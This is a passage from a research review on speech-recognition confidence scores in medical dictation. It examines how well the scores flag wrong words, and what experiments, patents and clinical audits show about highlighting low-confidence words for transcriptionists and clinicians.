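"Grown" is a common word that fits both the sound and the sentence, so it can score highly despite being wrong. "Rapamune" is correct, but it may get a low score and be marked if it appeared only a few times in the recognizer's training data. Rare words can also score too high. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021) reports that neural networks are usually overconfident on rare material, which in that paper meant unusual names in map searches. A wrong drug name could therefore go unmarked.

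The inserted "no" is the most dangerous of the three errors. Its score could well be higher than 0.72, because "no fever" is very common in medical notes and a recognizer trained on them would assign the phrase a high probability.

A confidence score does not reflect what would happen to the patient if the word were wrong. Word error rate has the same limitation. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes counting errors separately for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This method requires a correct transcript, so it can compare recognizers but can't mark errors in a new draft. An editing screen could use a similar list to apply a stricter confidence threshold to important words, though the list would also need to include negations and numbers.

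### From scores to marks

Some screens vary the strength of a word's mark with the confidence score instead of using a sharp cut-off. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson used a red underline that became paler as confidence rose. It was almost invisible above 0.9, so 0.9 was effectively their threshold.

Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of marked words that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong words that are marked. The draft about the groin mass has two wrong words, "grown" and "no". Suppose that "a", "with" and "She" score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, and that the remaining five words score above 0.95. Three possible thresholds give these results:

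| Threshold | Marked words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Rapamune | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.80 | no, Rapamune | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.95 | a, grown, with, no, She, Rapamune | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The highest threshold marks both errors but also covers more than half of the draft, so a reader may stop paying attention to the marks. The middle threshold marks only two words but leaves "grown" unmarked.

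Many speech recognition papers calculate precision and recall for correct words instead of errors. Because most words are correct, these figures look excellent even when the confidence scores are poor at finding mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues report both versions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. For Whisper's softmax scores on clean audiobook recordings, the area was 0.992 for finding correct words and 0.204 for finding errors.

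### A benchmark of nine systems

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 English recordings, each three minutes long, through nine systems, which gave 810 transcripts. They compared each transcript with a correct one, word by word, and checked how well low scores identified the errors. The table shows the averages for each system:

| System | Word error rate | Best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
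| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. The most accurate recognizer, Speechmatics, was no better than average at identifying its own errors.

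These results are optimistic because the team used the correct text to pick the threshold that gave each transcript the best balance of precision and recall. An editing screen has to use a threshold chosen in advance. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts, so any fixed value would have been wrong for many of them. A hospital also couldn't keep its threshold when it changed vendors, since the average best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 across systems.

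A buyer cannot always find out what a score represents. Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024), who built a transcript editor for intelligence analysts on Amazon's service, report that Amazon does not disclose how it calculates confidence.

A transcript's average confidence score correlated moderately to strongly with its word error rate, while a word's score correlated weakly to moderately with its correctness. Confidence scores may therefore be more useful for choosing which notes need a second reader than for finding the errors in those notes.

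Suppose a 500-word draft has 30 wrong words, and Whisper's average recall (0.54) and precision (0.48) apply. The screen would mark about 16 of the 30 errors and leave the other 14 unmarked. It would also mark about 18 correct words.

In this example, a marked word has a 48% chance of being wrong, compared with 6% for a word picked at random. But 14 of the 466 unmarked words (about 3%) are also wrong, so a clinician who checks only the marked words would sign a note with nearly half of its errors uncorrected.

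### When errors become rarer

As recognizers improve, precision tends to fall even if the scores remain equally good at separating right words from wrong ones. In the example, the screen marks 54% of the wrong words and 3.7% of the correct ones (about 18 of 470). If those two rates stay the same while the number of errors falls, the results for a 500-word draft are:

| Wrong words in the draft | Wrong words marked | Correct words marked | Precision |
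|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 48% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 18.3 | 23% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 8% |

With three errors in the draft, a reader would check about 20 marked words to find one or two of them. A lower threshold would mark fewer correct words but miss more errors.

Tests on real speech show a similar but not perfectly consistent pattern. When Aggarwal and colleagues used Whisper's softmax scores to find errors, they measured an area of 0.558 on a set of recordings with a 10.1% word error rate, but only 0.204 on the audiobooks, where the rate was 2.6%. The rarity of errors can't be the only cause, because the area was almost as low (0.220) on another set with a 7.1% error rate. A good recognizer's remaining errors may also be harder to detect, since the wrong words are more likely to sound right and fit the sentence.

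### Better estimators

One way researchers have tried to improve confidence scores is by recalibrating them. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67, though the same token still ranks first. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) found that a strong simple method is to combine temperature scaling with entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread across all the tokens.

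The second is to train a separate model to predict whether each word is correct. Li and colleagues added a small network that takes information from inside the recognizer and learns from transcripts in which every token is labelled right or wrong. This reduced overconfidence, but *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that the benefit shrinks as recordings become less like the training data.

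Better calibration makes scores match accuracy more closely, but it doesn't necessarily produce better marks, because marking depends on whether wrong words score lower than correct ones. If every score of 0.9 became 0.7, lowering the threshold to match would mark the same words. On audiobook recordings, a module that Jia and Van hamme designed reduced the largest gap between score and accuracy from 17.9 to 8.2 percentage points, but the chance that a correct word scored higher than a wrong one also fell, from 93.1% to 89.9%. The module's scores would be more useful for judging how far to trust a particular word, but slightly worse for deciding which words to mark.

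Aggarwal and colleagues had more success at separating right words from wrong ones. They retrained a copy of Whisper to take a recording and its finished transcript and score each word. The area under the curve for finding errors in the audiobooks rose from 0.204 to 0.643. The retrained model also outperformed another company's built-in confidence scores on that company's own transcripts (0.747 against 0.510). The largest version is slower and needs much more computing power than a small add-on module, but the delay would probably be acceptable in a back-end service that already takes an hour to return a note.

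The benchmark of nine systems therefore shows what ordinary scores could do in 2025, and better scores are possible. It is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to clinical dictation, because these experiments used audiobooks, crowd-sourced recordings and other general speech. Training on the kind of speech to be scored clearly helps. When Jia and Van hamme retrained their module, without changing the recognizer, on 20,000 recordings from a collection it had handled badly, the largest gap between score and accuracy fell from 32.8 to 12.2 points. Hospitals with back-end dictation have archives of recordings and corrected drafts that could be used for the same kind of training, provided someone first separates corrections of recognition errors from deliberate changes to the text.

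### Words that are missing

None of these improvements solves the problem of deletions, which have no confidence scores. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 deletions from their benchmark, so their recall figures cover only errors that appear in the transcript.

In the drafts that Zhou and colleagues examined, deletions made up 34.7% of the errors. If the same share applied to the 500-word example, there would be about 16 missing words in addition to the 30 wrong ones. The screen would still mark only 16 of these 46 errors, so recall would fall from 54% to about 35%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different kinds of speech.

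Confusion networks offer a partial solution through the null word. If the null word has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the recognizer prints nothing, but the software still has a record that "no" may be missing. Vertanen and Kristensson used such records to show likely deletions as gaps in the text. The method works only if the missing word was in the lattice, and the softmax scores of end-to-end models have no direct equivalent.

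A separate model can instead try to predict where words are missing. Qiu, He and colleagues trained one to estimate how many words were missing before, between and after the printed words (*Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction*, 2021). This slightly improved their estimates of each recording's overall accuracy, but they don't report how often the model found the right gap. *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that predicting missing words worked less well than scoring printed ones, possibly because there were too few missing words to learn from.

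A deletion sometimes shows up as a low score on the next word. In one of Qiu's examples, the speaker said "Upsal at" and the recognizer printed only "absolut". A model trained only on the printed words gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, while one also trained on deletions and whole-recording accuracy gave it 0.24. Highlighting "absolut" could lead an editor with the audio to the missing word. But if the recognizer turns "has no chest pain" into "has chest pain", the remaining words are all correct and may all score highly, in which case nothing would be highlighted.

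## Whether marking low-confidence words improved correction

Confidence marks have not helped people correct more errors overall, and there is little evidence that they save time. In the most detailed experiment, people found more of the marked errors but apparently fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants in the experiments corrected newspaper sentences, voicemail messages, short phrases or recorded German speech, and none of the experiments involved clinicians or medical notes.

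Marking low-confidence words could help in three ways, and the studies did not all measure the same one. Readers might find more errors, correct more errors, or do the same work in less time. Finding and correcting are separate outcomes because a person can notice a wrong word without knowing the right one. A transcriptionist with the recording can usually correct an error after finding it, but a clinician who reads the note a day later may have only memory to rely on.

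### Early tests of speed

In *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001) describe a dictation program that highlighted words with a confidence score below 0.6. Fifteen people dictated to it and corrected the transcripts by repeating words, spelling them aloud, writing them by hand, using pen gestures, or typing. They made corrections no faster with the highlighting than without it.

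Two features of the experiment made it hard for highlighting to save time. First, the recognizer got about one word in four wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that at that rate users ignore the highlights and check everything. Second, fixing an error was slow, because participants often needed several attempts. In tests on the recorded corrections, the software recognized a repeated word or phrase only 43% of the time, or 53% when it took the preceding words into account. Finding errors slightly faster would therefore barely affect the total time.

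The threshold correctly classified 89% of words as right or wrong, which is also less accurate than it sounds. If a quarter of the words are wrong, highlighting nothing would classify 75% of them correctly.

Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) reported a more favourable result in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* Their editor highlighted suspect words and had a command that moved the cursor to the next one. Participants in their study corrected text 13% faster with the highlighting, according to Vertanen's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition* (2009). Endo's mathematical model had predicted 46%, and the team did not report whether the 13% was statistically significant.

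Endo's participants had to correct every error in transcripts with simulated word error rates of 10% to 19%. Final accuracy was therefore the same with and without marks, and the experiment measured only time. Because participants had to keep looking until they found every error, it also could not show the main risk of marks, which is that in ordinary editing people may overlook unmarked errors and leave them in the text. Some of the time saved could also have come from the cursor command.

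Two other studies that researchers cite on this question did not compare marked transcripts with unmarked ones. Feng and Sears (2004) used confidence scores to choose where a hands-free user's cursor would stop. Vertanen reports that in simulations, stopping at likely errors took slightly fewer commands than stopping at regular intervals, but that the trial with real users did not compare the two.

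Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) shaded words by confidence in voicemail transcripts that people then corrected, but the experiment compared two editing methods, a menu of alternatives and ordinary typing. People who used the menu spent less time replaying the audio. They rated the shading 4.1 out of 5 for help in identifying mistakes, an opinion that doesn't measure how many mistakes they found. Kuhn and colleagues cite this study as evidence that highlighting slightly improves accuracy without changing speed, but a comparison of two editing methods can't show that.

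Confidence marks have had mixed results for people who read a transcript without correcting it. Vertanen describes an experiment in which participants listened to a recording while reading its transcript, and the marks did not affect how much they understood. Kuhn and colleagues review similar work on captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. Those readers liked the idea of confidence marks but found them neither useful nor disruptive when they tried them. One study found that readers understood more when captions highlighted the words that were probably correct, but others found no benefit.

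### Finding errors without fixing them

Vertanen and Kristensson designed their 2008 experiment to measure only error detection. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 33 on a university campus. Each person dictated 40 newspaper paragraphs of about 20 words each, half with confidence marks and half without, and the order varied between participants.

A participant read a paragraph on the screen and spoke it aloud, and then the recognizer's transcript replaced it. The participant clicked on every word that seemed wrong, and the software corrected those that were. Correcting an error therefore took no time beyond finding it. Participants also had an advantage over most clinicians, because they had read and spoken the correct text only seconds earlier.

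The recognizer's word error rate averaged 8.5% and ranged from 4.2% to 15.9% across participants. The researchers had aimed for about 8% because they measured 7.9% when 24 beginners used Dragon, a commercial dictation program, at the time. The marks were fading red underlines, visible only under words with confidence scores of about 0.9 or less.

| | Without marks | With marks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
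| All errors found | 81% | 84% | 0.39 |
| Errors scoring 0.9 or less (visible mark) | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Errors scoring above 0.9 (no visible mark) | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 0.37 |

The differences in total errors found and in time could easily be due to chance, but the difference for visibly marked errors almost certainly isn't. The software recorded confidence scores even when it showed no marks, so the researchers could compare the same kind of error on both screens. Without marks, people found 81% of low-confidence errors and 82% of high-confidence errors, so the low-confidence errors were no easier to see. The rise to 92% with underlines is therefore good evidence that the underlines helped.

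The fall from 82% to 71% is less certain because each participant met only about 34 errors on each screen, and perhaps a dozen of those had no visible mark. Overlooking one more unmarked error would lower that person's score by about eight points. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the marks and stopped checking the other words, but they inferred this from clicks, not from where people looked.

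The timings also don't quite fit the explanation that participants skipped the unmarked words. Skipping should have made them faster, but they took slightly longer with marks than without. They may have used the time they saved to look harder at the marked words. Participants needed about a quarter of a second per word to check a paragraph even when it had no errors, and about twice that when the word error rate reached 10%.

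Participants didn't click on every red underline just to remove it, which the researchers had worried they would do. Over 20 paragraphs, participants clicked on correct words an average of 4.1 times with the underlines and 5.4 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants liked the marks more than their results justified, and 69% preferred the marked version. One said that it "drew attention to subtle errors that might otherwise have been missed", while another wrote, "I ignored the underlining!" Vertanen warns against reading much into the preference, because people are reluctant to criticize a system in front of the person who built it.

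### Gaps for missing words

The same experiment included the only test here of a visible mark for deletions. Where the confusion network's null word (no word spoken) won but had a low probability, the screen showed a gap with a red underline. The width of the gap was:

width in pixels = 1 + 15 × (1 − c)

Here c is the null word's probability. The gap is seven pixels wide when c is 0.6 and less than two pixels wide when c is 0.95, so the least certain gaps were the easiest to see and click on.

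Marking made no statistically significant difference to the share of errors participants found for any error type. They found 73% of deletions both with and without marks, 85% of substitutions with marks and 81% without, and 85% of insertions with marks and 86% without.

This is weak evidence against showing gaps. Deletions made up 19% of the errors, or about six per person on each screen, so the experiment could have detected only a large benefit. The results also don't separate deletions that had a visible gap from those that had none. The gaps could have been in the wrong places, or people could have missed them.

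Without marks, deletions were already the hardest errors to find, and they made up a larger share (35%) of the errors in Zhou's clinical drafts.

### Correcting current transcripts live

Speech recognizers changed fundamentally after 2008, and Kuhn and colleagues tested whether marks from a current system worked any better. They asked 36 native German speakers to correct three German transcripts made by Whisper, with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Each recording played only once, and participants had to edit the text while listening. Each person used three screens in varying order: one without marks, one with a confidence threshold that balanced missed errors against false alarms, and one with a threshold of 0.99, which produced many more marks.

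| | No marks | Balanced marks | Many marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked | None | About 4% | 13–21% |
| Average cut in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a marked error, relative to an unmarked one | n/a | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 7) | n/a | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The error rate fell by nearly the same amount on all three screens, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). The experiment can't show whether marks save time, because the recording determined how fast participants worked. Participants' ratings of how efficient each screen felt were also nearly the same.

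Marks did affect which errors people edited. With balanced marks, the odds that a participant edited a marked error were 2.64 times the odds for an unmarked one (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 3.73). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of odds can differ from a ratio of rates. For example, editing 60% of marked errors and 36% of unmarked ones would give about the same odds ratio, although the first rate is only about 1.7 times the second.

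This comparison is weaker than Vertanen and Kristensson's because the marked and unmarked errors are different errors on the same screen. Whisper's low-confidence errors might be obvious nonsense that people would have edited anyway. Editing a word also doesn't always correct it, since the new word can be wrong.

With many marks, the ratio fell to 1.31, and the confidence interval (0.84 to 2.03) includes 1, meaning no effect. The transcripts in the collection averaged 466 words in three minutes, so a screen that marked 13% to 21% of the words would have shown a new mark every two or three seconds. Participants rated these marks as too frequent and mostly wrong. Of the 16 people who commented on highlighting, ten called it irritating and seven said they began to ignore it after a while.

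Participants were split mainly between balanced marks and no marks. The paper reports 18 preferences for balanced marks, 16 for no marks and four for many marks, and two people with no preference. These add up to 40, but only 36 people took part, so the counts can't be converted into reliable percentages.

Live correction is also harder than reviewing a note. Participants had to listen, read and type at once, and they removed only about half of the errors on any screen. A clinician reviewing a note can stop and reread a sentence, so looking at marked words first might be less of a disadvantage. Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be equally ineffective when people can take their time, but they did not test this.

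### Slowing down doubtful sentences

Low-confidence words can also be marked in audio. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) studied error detection for people who can't see a screen or can't look at one while they dictate. They recruited 48 sighted online workers, who each spoke 40 phrases of five to ten words. Google's recognizer transcribed the phrases with a word error rate of 15%, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. The participant then judged whether it contained an error.

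The software slowed down whole phrases rather than individual words. If a phrase's confidence score was below 0.93, it read the phrase at 140 words per minute instead of 200. Another version kept the normal speed and played a one-second beep before these phrases.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.52 seconds |
| Slow for every phrase | 76% | 5.43 seconds |
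| Slow for doubtful phrases only | 85% | 4.85 seconds |
| Beep before doubtful phrases | 79% | 5.42 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference in correct judgements was between slowing the doubtful phrases and slowing every phrase (p = 0.002). The abstract reports this as a 12% relative improvement, but slowing every phrase was the worst of the four methods. The gain over normal speed was five percentage points and could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

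The tests on subgroups of phrases deserve little weight. For ordinary phrases without rare words, the paper gives p = 0.0001 for the difference between 84.7% at normal speed and 83.5% when every phrase was slow. With 48 people and five such phrases each, the difference is about three phrases out of 240.

Even so, marking whole phrases has an advantage over marking single words. In a pilot test, the threshold was supposed to catch 85% of the phrases that contained an error, while flagging a quarter of the correct ones. Word marks from current systems catch only about half of the wrong words. A slow phrase also draws attention to every word in it, including wrong words with high scores. This is consistent with Kuhn's benchmark, in which average confidence predicted a transcript's accuracy better than a single word's score predicted whether that word was correct.

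The disadvantage is that the listener still has to find the error. Across all four methods, participants located only 49% of the individual errors. They found 62% of deletions but only 2% of insertions. Missing words were easier to locate here than in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, where the original had disappeared, perhaps because participants here marked errors on a copy of the original sentence and so had something to compare the text with. However, the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

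### How many errors the marks have to cover

Vertanen and Kristensson's results can be used to estimate when marks would do more good than harm. The overall effect depends on recall, the share of all errors that are marked:

overall gain = recall × gain on marked errors − (1 − recall) × loss on unmarked errors

Correction of marked errors rose 11 percentage points (from 81% to 92%), while correction of unmarked errors fell 11 points (from 82% to 71%). Marks therefore improve correction overall only if they cover more than half of all errors. None of the papers gives this threshold. It is calculated from the experiment's averages and is only as reliable as they are.

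The researchers don't directly report recall, the share of errors that were marked, but there are two ways to estimate it. If people found 92% of marked errors, 71% of unmarked ones and 84% overall, then about 62% of the errors had visible marks. Alternatively, 3.4% of words without a visible underline were wrong. With a word error rate of 8.5%, this implies that the marks covered roughly 65% of errors. Using 65% in the formula gives an overall gain of about three points, which matches the observed rise from 81% to 84%.

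The thesis's conclusion states that the system failed to underline 3% of erroneous words. This figure is probably a mistake, since it would mean that recall was 97% and that participants found about 91% of all errors. Vertanen describes the marks as being at "a break-even point" because they neither helped nor hurt overall.

In Kuhn's benchmark of nine systems, recall ranged from 36% to 64%. If marking raised correction of marked errors by 11 points and lowered correction of unmarked errors by 11 points, its overall effect would range from a three-point loss to a three-point gain. Whisper, with 54% recall, would gain less than one point. These figures leave out deletions. Counting deletions at the rate found in clinical drafts lowers Whisper's recall to about 35%, and marking would then lower overall correction by about three points. This estimate assumes that readers neglect missing words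 as much as other unmarked errors, which nobody has tested.

The loss on unmarked errors is the weakest number in the calculation. From the published test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on marked errors runs from about 5 to 17 points. For unmarked errors, it runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 24. The table keeps the gain on marked errors at 11 points and shows how much the result depends on the loss:

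| Recall | No loss on unmarked errors | 11-point loss | 24-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | +4.0 | −3.1 | −11.4 |
| 54% | +5.9 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| 64% | +7.0 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| 90% | +9.9 | +8.8 | +7.5 |

Any useful mark is worth having if there is no loss, but with a loss of 24 points, marks help only once they cover about 69% of all errors. No system in the benchmark covered that many.

A larger experiment could settle this. Judging by how much Vertanen and Kristensson's participants varied, an experiment with about 40 people would have a good chance of detecting an 11-point loss. Kuhn's data might already partly answer the question, because different participants saw the same transcripts with and without marks. The paper does not report whether people missed the same unmarked error more often when other words were marked, but the data could be used to check.

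A hospital also couldn't solve the problem by raising the threshold until the marks covered enough errors. The formula treats the gain and the loss as fixed, but both probably depend on the number of marks. In Kuhn's experiment, people stopped responding clearly to marks when there were too many. If the screen underlined only very likely errors, recall would fall, and Vertanen suggests that users might decide the rest of the text needed no proofreading, which would increase the loss on unmarked errors.

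The calculation also counts every error equally. The relevant figure for patient safety is recall for clinically significant errors, which no experiment has measured. It could be lower than recall for all errors, because plausible errors such as "grown mass" may well receive high confidence scores.

### Better scores and unmarked words

The best argument for marking low-confidence words is that accurate marks help people catch errors. Participants in the 2008 experiment were checking sentences they had just spoken, yet they missed about one in five low-confidence errors when the words weren't marked. They missed fewer than one in ten when the words were marked, and they didn't click on more correct words or take measurably longer.

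Better confidence scores should therefore help, as Vertanen and Kristensson expect. If marks covered 90% of errors and people behaved as they did in 2008, people would find about 90% of all errors instead of 81%, nearly halving the number they missed. Such scores may be achievable, since models trained to estimate confidence have already produced much better scores than ordinary ones on some general speech.

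Vertanen also suggests that marks could become more useful as recognizers improve, because people who rarely see an error may start to assume that the text is right. His data provide some support for this. In 7% of the paragraphs, participants corrected none of the errors, and this happened only when the word error rate was below 20%. But when errors are rare, most marks fall on correct words, which could lead people to ignore the marks. None of these experiments used a recognizer with an average word error rate below 5%, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

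The best argument against marking low-confidence words is that it saves time only if people read unmarked words less carefully, which also makes them miss errors in those words. Someone who reads every word with equal care may still find more errors with the marks, but is unlikely to finish sooner. No experiment has found both a clear gain in accuracy and a clear saving in time.

Marks may also leave behind the errors that are hardest to catch later. Based on the averages from the 2008 experiment and a recall of 62%, high-confidence errors made up about 37% of the errors that participants missed without marks and about 69% of those they missed with marks. Participants missed slightly fewer errors in total with marks, but the recognizer had scored most of the missed errors as almost certainly right. If the same happened in a clinical note, the confidence scores would not help a later reader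 find those errors.

Warning people that the marks can be wrong may not stop them from missing unmarked errors. Kuhn and colleagues told participants that marked words were not always wrong and unmarked words were not always right. With balanced marks, participants were still much more likely to edit marked errors than unmarked ones, and they left about half of all errors in the text.

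## Who corrects the draft, and what happens to marks in practice

No published trial appears to have tested confidence marks with medical transcriptionists or clinicians, and there is little evidence that medical dictation products have commonly shown them. The effect of a mark probably depends on who sees it. A transcriptionist can replay the audio behind a doubtful word, while a clinician often has to rely on memory. Clinicians also leave some obvious marks untouched. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 16 of the 217 signed notes still had blanks that a transcriptionist had left for the physician to fill.

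### Products that showed confidence marks

Confidence marks are an old idea, but that doesn't mean medical editors have long worked with them. *Speech recognition confidence level display* (Lai and Vergo, 1999), a patent IBM filed in December 1997, describes a dictation screen that colours each word according to its confidence score and lets the user choose the colours and thresholds. Its example of an easily missed error is a medical one, "there are no signs of cancer" transcribed without the "no". Lai and Vergo claim that their method deals with deletions as well as wrong words, but it would draw attention to the missing "no" only if a neighbouring word happened to get a low score.

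*System for correction of speech recognition results with confidence level indication* (Stanglmayr, 2006) describes a tool for correctors at a transcription service, for which Philips first filed a patent application in March 2003. The corrector presses a foot switch to play the recording, and the screen highlights each word as it is heard. The highlight changes colour if the word's confidence score is at or below a threshold, such as 80% of the maximum. The colour disappears when playback moves on.

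Stanglmayr chose temporary marks because he thought permanent ones would distract the corrector from the rest of the document. Participants in Vertanen and Kristensson's later study seemed to be distracted in this way, since they found fewer of the unmarked errors. Stanglmayr says his features proved advantageous but gives no test results.

M*Modal, the dictation company, took a different approach in a patent family that began in July 2005. Schubert, Fritsch and colleagues (2014), in *Content-based audio playback emphasis*, propose to slow the recording where the draft is likely to be wrong or where an error would matter most. Their software gives each stretch of audio a score for its relevance and another for the likelihood that the draft is correct, and then calculates:

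emphasis = relevance / likelihood of being correct

playback speed = normal speed / emphasis

Suppose ordinary words have a relevance of 1 and drug names 1.5. An ordinary word with a 0.75 likelihood of being correct has an emphasis of 1.33, so the software plays it at 75% of normal speed. A drug name with the same likelihood has an emphasis of 2 and plays at half speed.

This would address a weakness of ordinary confidence marks, which ignore a word's clinical importance. The patent also covers cases where the printed word is unimportant but the recognizer's second choice was important. For example, the software could also slow the audio where the recognizer printed "a" but nearly printed "no". Because the corrector hears the audio, they could notice a word missing from the draft, provided the software slows the right stretch.

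Patents don't establish whether hospitals used the designs they describe. The best evidence of clinical use comes from an interview in Radiology Today, a trade magazine, with David Marichal, chief information officer of a radiology practice in Lakeland, Florida. In November 2008 the practice began using GE's Centricity Precision Reporting, which ran on M*Modal's technology. After dictating, radiologists saw their report with some text highlighted in red for correction. They could correct and sign the report themselves if there was only a little red, or send it to an editor if there was too much.

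Marichal estimated that two or three of the eight radiologists on a shift always edited their own reports, while the others edited some and sent the rest to an editor. He considered this a success because only one physician had been willing to commit to the practice's previous speech recognition system. He did not explain what triggered the red highlighting, which may have been low confidence or something else, such as a missing section. He also gave no error counts.

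If the red did reflect confidence, the radiologists used it in a way that the laboratory experiments did not test. They looked at how much red a report contained to decide whether to correct it themselves or send it to an editor. Kuhn's benchmark suggests that confidence scores are better suited to this decision than to finding individual errors, since the decision doesn't require every mark to be right. The risk is that a report with little red contains wrong words that received high confidence scores, because only the radiologist would then check it.

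Manuals for current products could show whether confidence marks are common today. Microsoft's *Report Editor screen elements*, in the documentation for its radiology product PowerScribe One, lists an on-demand spellcheck and a find-and-replace tool among the proofreading aids. Neither is likely to find a wrong word that is spelled correctly unless the radiologist already suspects it. But the product may have other aids, so this is not evidence that it lacks confidence marks.

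Companies have had designs for confidence marks since the late 1990s, and at least one radiology product highlighted doubtful text in 2008, but this doesn't show that medical editors commonly saw such marks. Zhou and colleagues don't mention whether the transcriptionists in their study had them, so the transcriptionists' large reduction in errors is not evidence for or against marking.

### The recording or the memory of the patient

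Schubert and colleagues point out that a speaker might be able to proofread a draft just by reading it, because the content is still fresh in mind, but that anyone else usually has to listen to the recording. If the software transcribes "lithium" as "Lasix", a transcriptionist can correct the error by listening, without knowing anything about the patient, and a clinician who remembers the patient can correct it without the audio.

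A transcriptionist could use a confidence mark to find the part of the recording to replay, which would usually settle what was said. A clinician who doesn't have the recording and only half remembers a marked dose may have to check the patient's chart or guess.

Clinicians also do much more than correct errors when they edit. *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (2018) examined 649 progress notes by nine physicians at two teaching hospitals in Seattle. The physicians dictated into a portable recorder during ward rounds and later edited the software's draft at a workstation. No transcriptionist took part, and the hospitals did not archive the audio.

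Only 60% of the words in the average final note came from the dictated draft. The physicians added the other 40% while editing, mostly in long passages of new material such as test results and treatment plans. They pasted some of it from the patient's earlier notes. Confidence marks could therefore have covered at most 60% of the words in these notes, since a recognizer has no score for typed or pasted text. The physicians would also have had to divide their attention between the marks and finishing the note.

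The physicians corrected less than 3% of the dictated words for errors that affected accuracy. When two physicians read prepared notes aloud in a small test, the recognizer's error rate was about 5%. Some of the gap could be errors that the physicians never corrected, but some is probably due to harmless errors and to the difference between reading aloud and dictating. The researchers had no audio, so they could not check. One of the nine physicians dictated whole notes and edited them very little, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the physician hardly read them.

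Transcriptionists, by contrast, are paid to edit. In Zhou's study they changed the style of 180 of the 217 notes and rearranged 37, usually because the physician had asked them to. In *The Human Touch* (Roop, 2015), Susan Dooley, then president of a US association for transcriptionists, estimated that reviewing drafts costs $70 an hour for physicians and $16 for documentation specialists. At those rates, a specialist could spend more than four times as long on each note for the same money. Dooley's estimate was informal and she had an interest in the result, but few people would dispute that physicians cost much more.

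### An audit of 2,391 dictations

Roop's article is mainly about an audit by Gary David, a sociologist at Bentley University, and colleagues. They worked with 79 experienced transcriptionists to identify errors in 2,391 dictation files during one working day. For inpatient records, they counted these errors:

| | Speech recognition with editing | Ordinary transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 153 | 20 |
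| Major errors | 403 | 82 |

The most common critical errors were wrong patient names, drug names and doses. Roop presents the audit as evidence that physicians using only speech recognition make critical errors far more often than experienced transcriptionists do.

The counts can't support that conclusion without the number of files in each group, which Roop does not give. If speech recognition had handled about eight times as many files as ordinary transcription, the rate of critical errors would have been about the same in both groups. It is also unclear whether any of these errors reached a signed note. Dooley says documentation specialists corrected them. If she is right, the audit can't show how many of the errors physicians would have missed on their own.

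Roop reports that the audit found 315,000 errors per million dictations, or about one error for every three dictations. The software drafts in Zhou's study had more than 37 errors each, which suggests that David's team counted only certain kinds of error, not every misrecognized word.

Some of the errors may have been the doctors' own. David told Roop that the study confirmed "that doctors make mistakes when they dictate". When a doctor says the wrong dose, an accurate recognizer prints the wrong dose and may give it a high confidence score. Confidence marks do not help catch such errors, but a transcriptionist who knows the usual dose can query it.

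### Whether a draft saves transcriptionists time

A draft doesn't always make a transcriptionist faster. Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003), in *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid*, ran a trial in endocrinology and psychiatry. They randomly assigned physicians' dictations to either ordinary transcription or speech recognition followed by editing, and also randomly assigned the secretaries and transcriptionists.

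The secretaries in endocrinology were 87.3% as productive with the software drafts as with ordinary transcription (95% confidence interval 83.3% to 92.3%), so the same amount of dictation took them about 15% longer. Productivity fell by a similar amount among the psychiatry staff. Results also varied significantly with the physician who dictated, the secretary who edited and the type of note.

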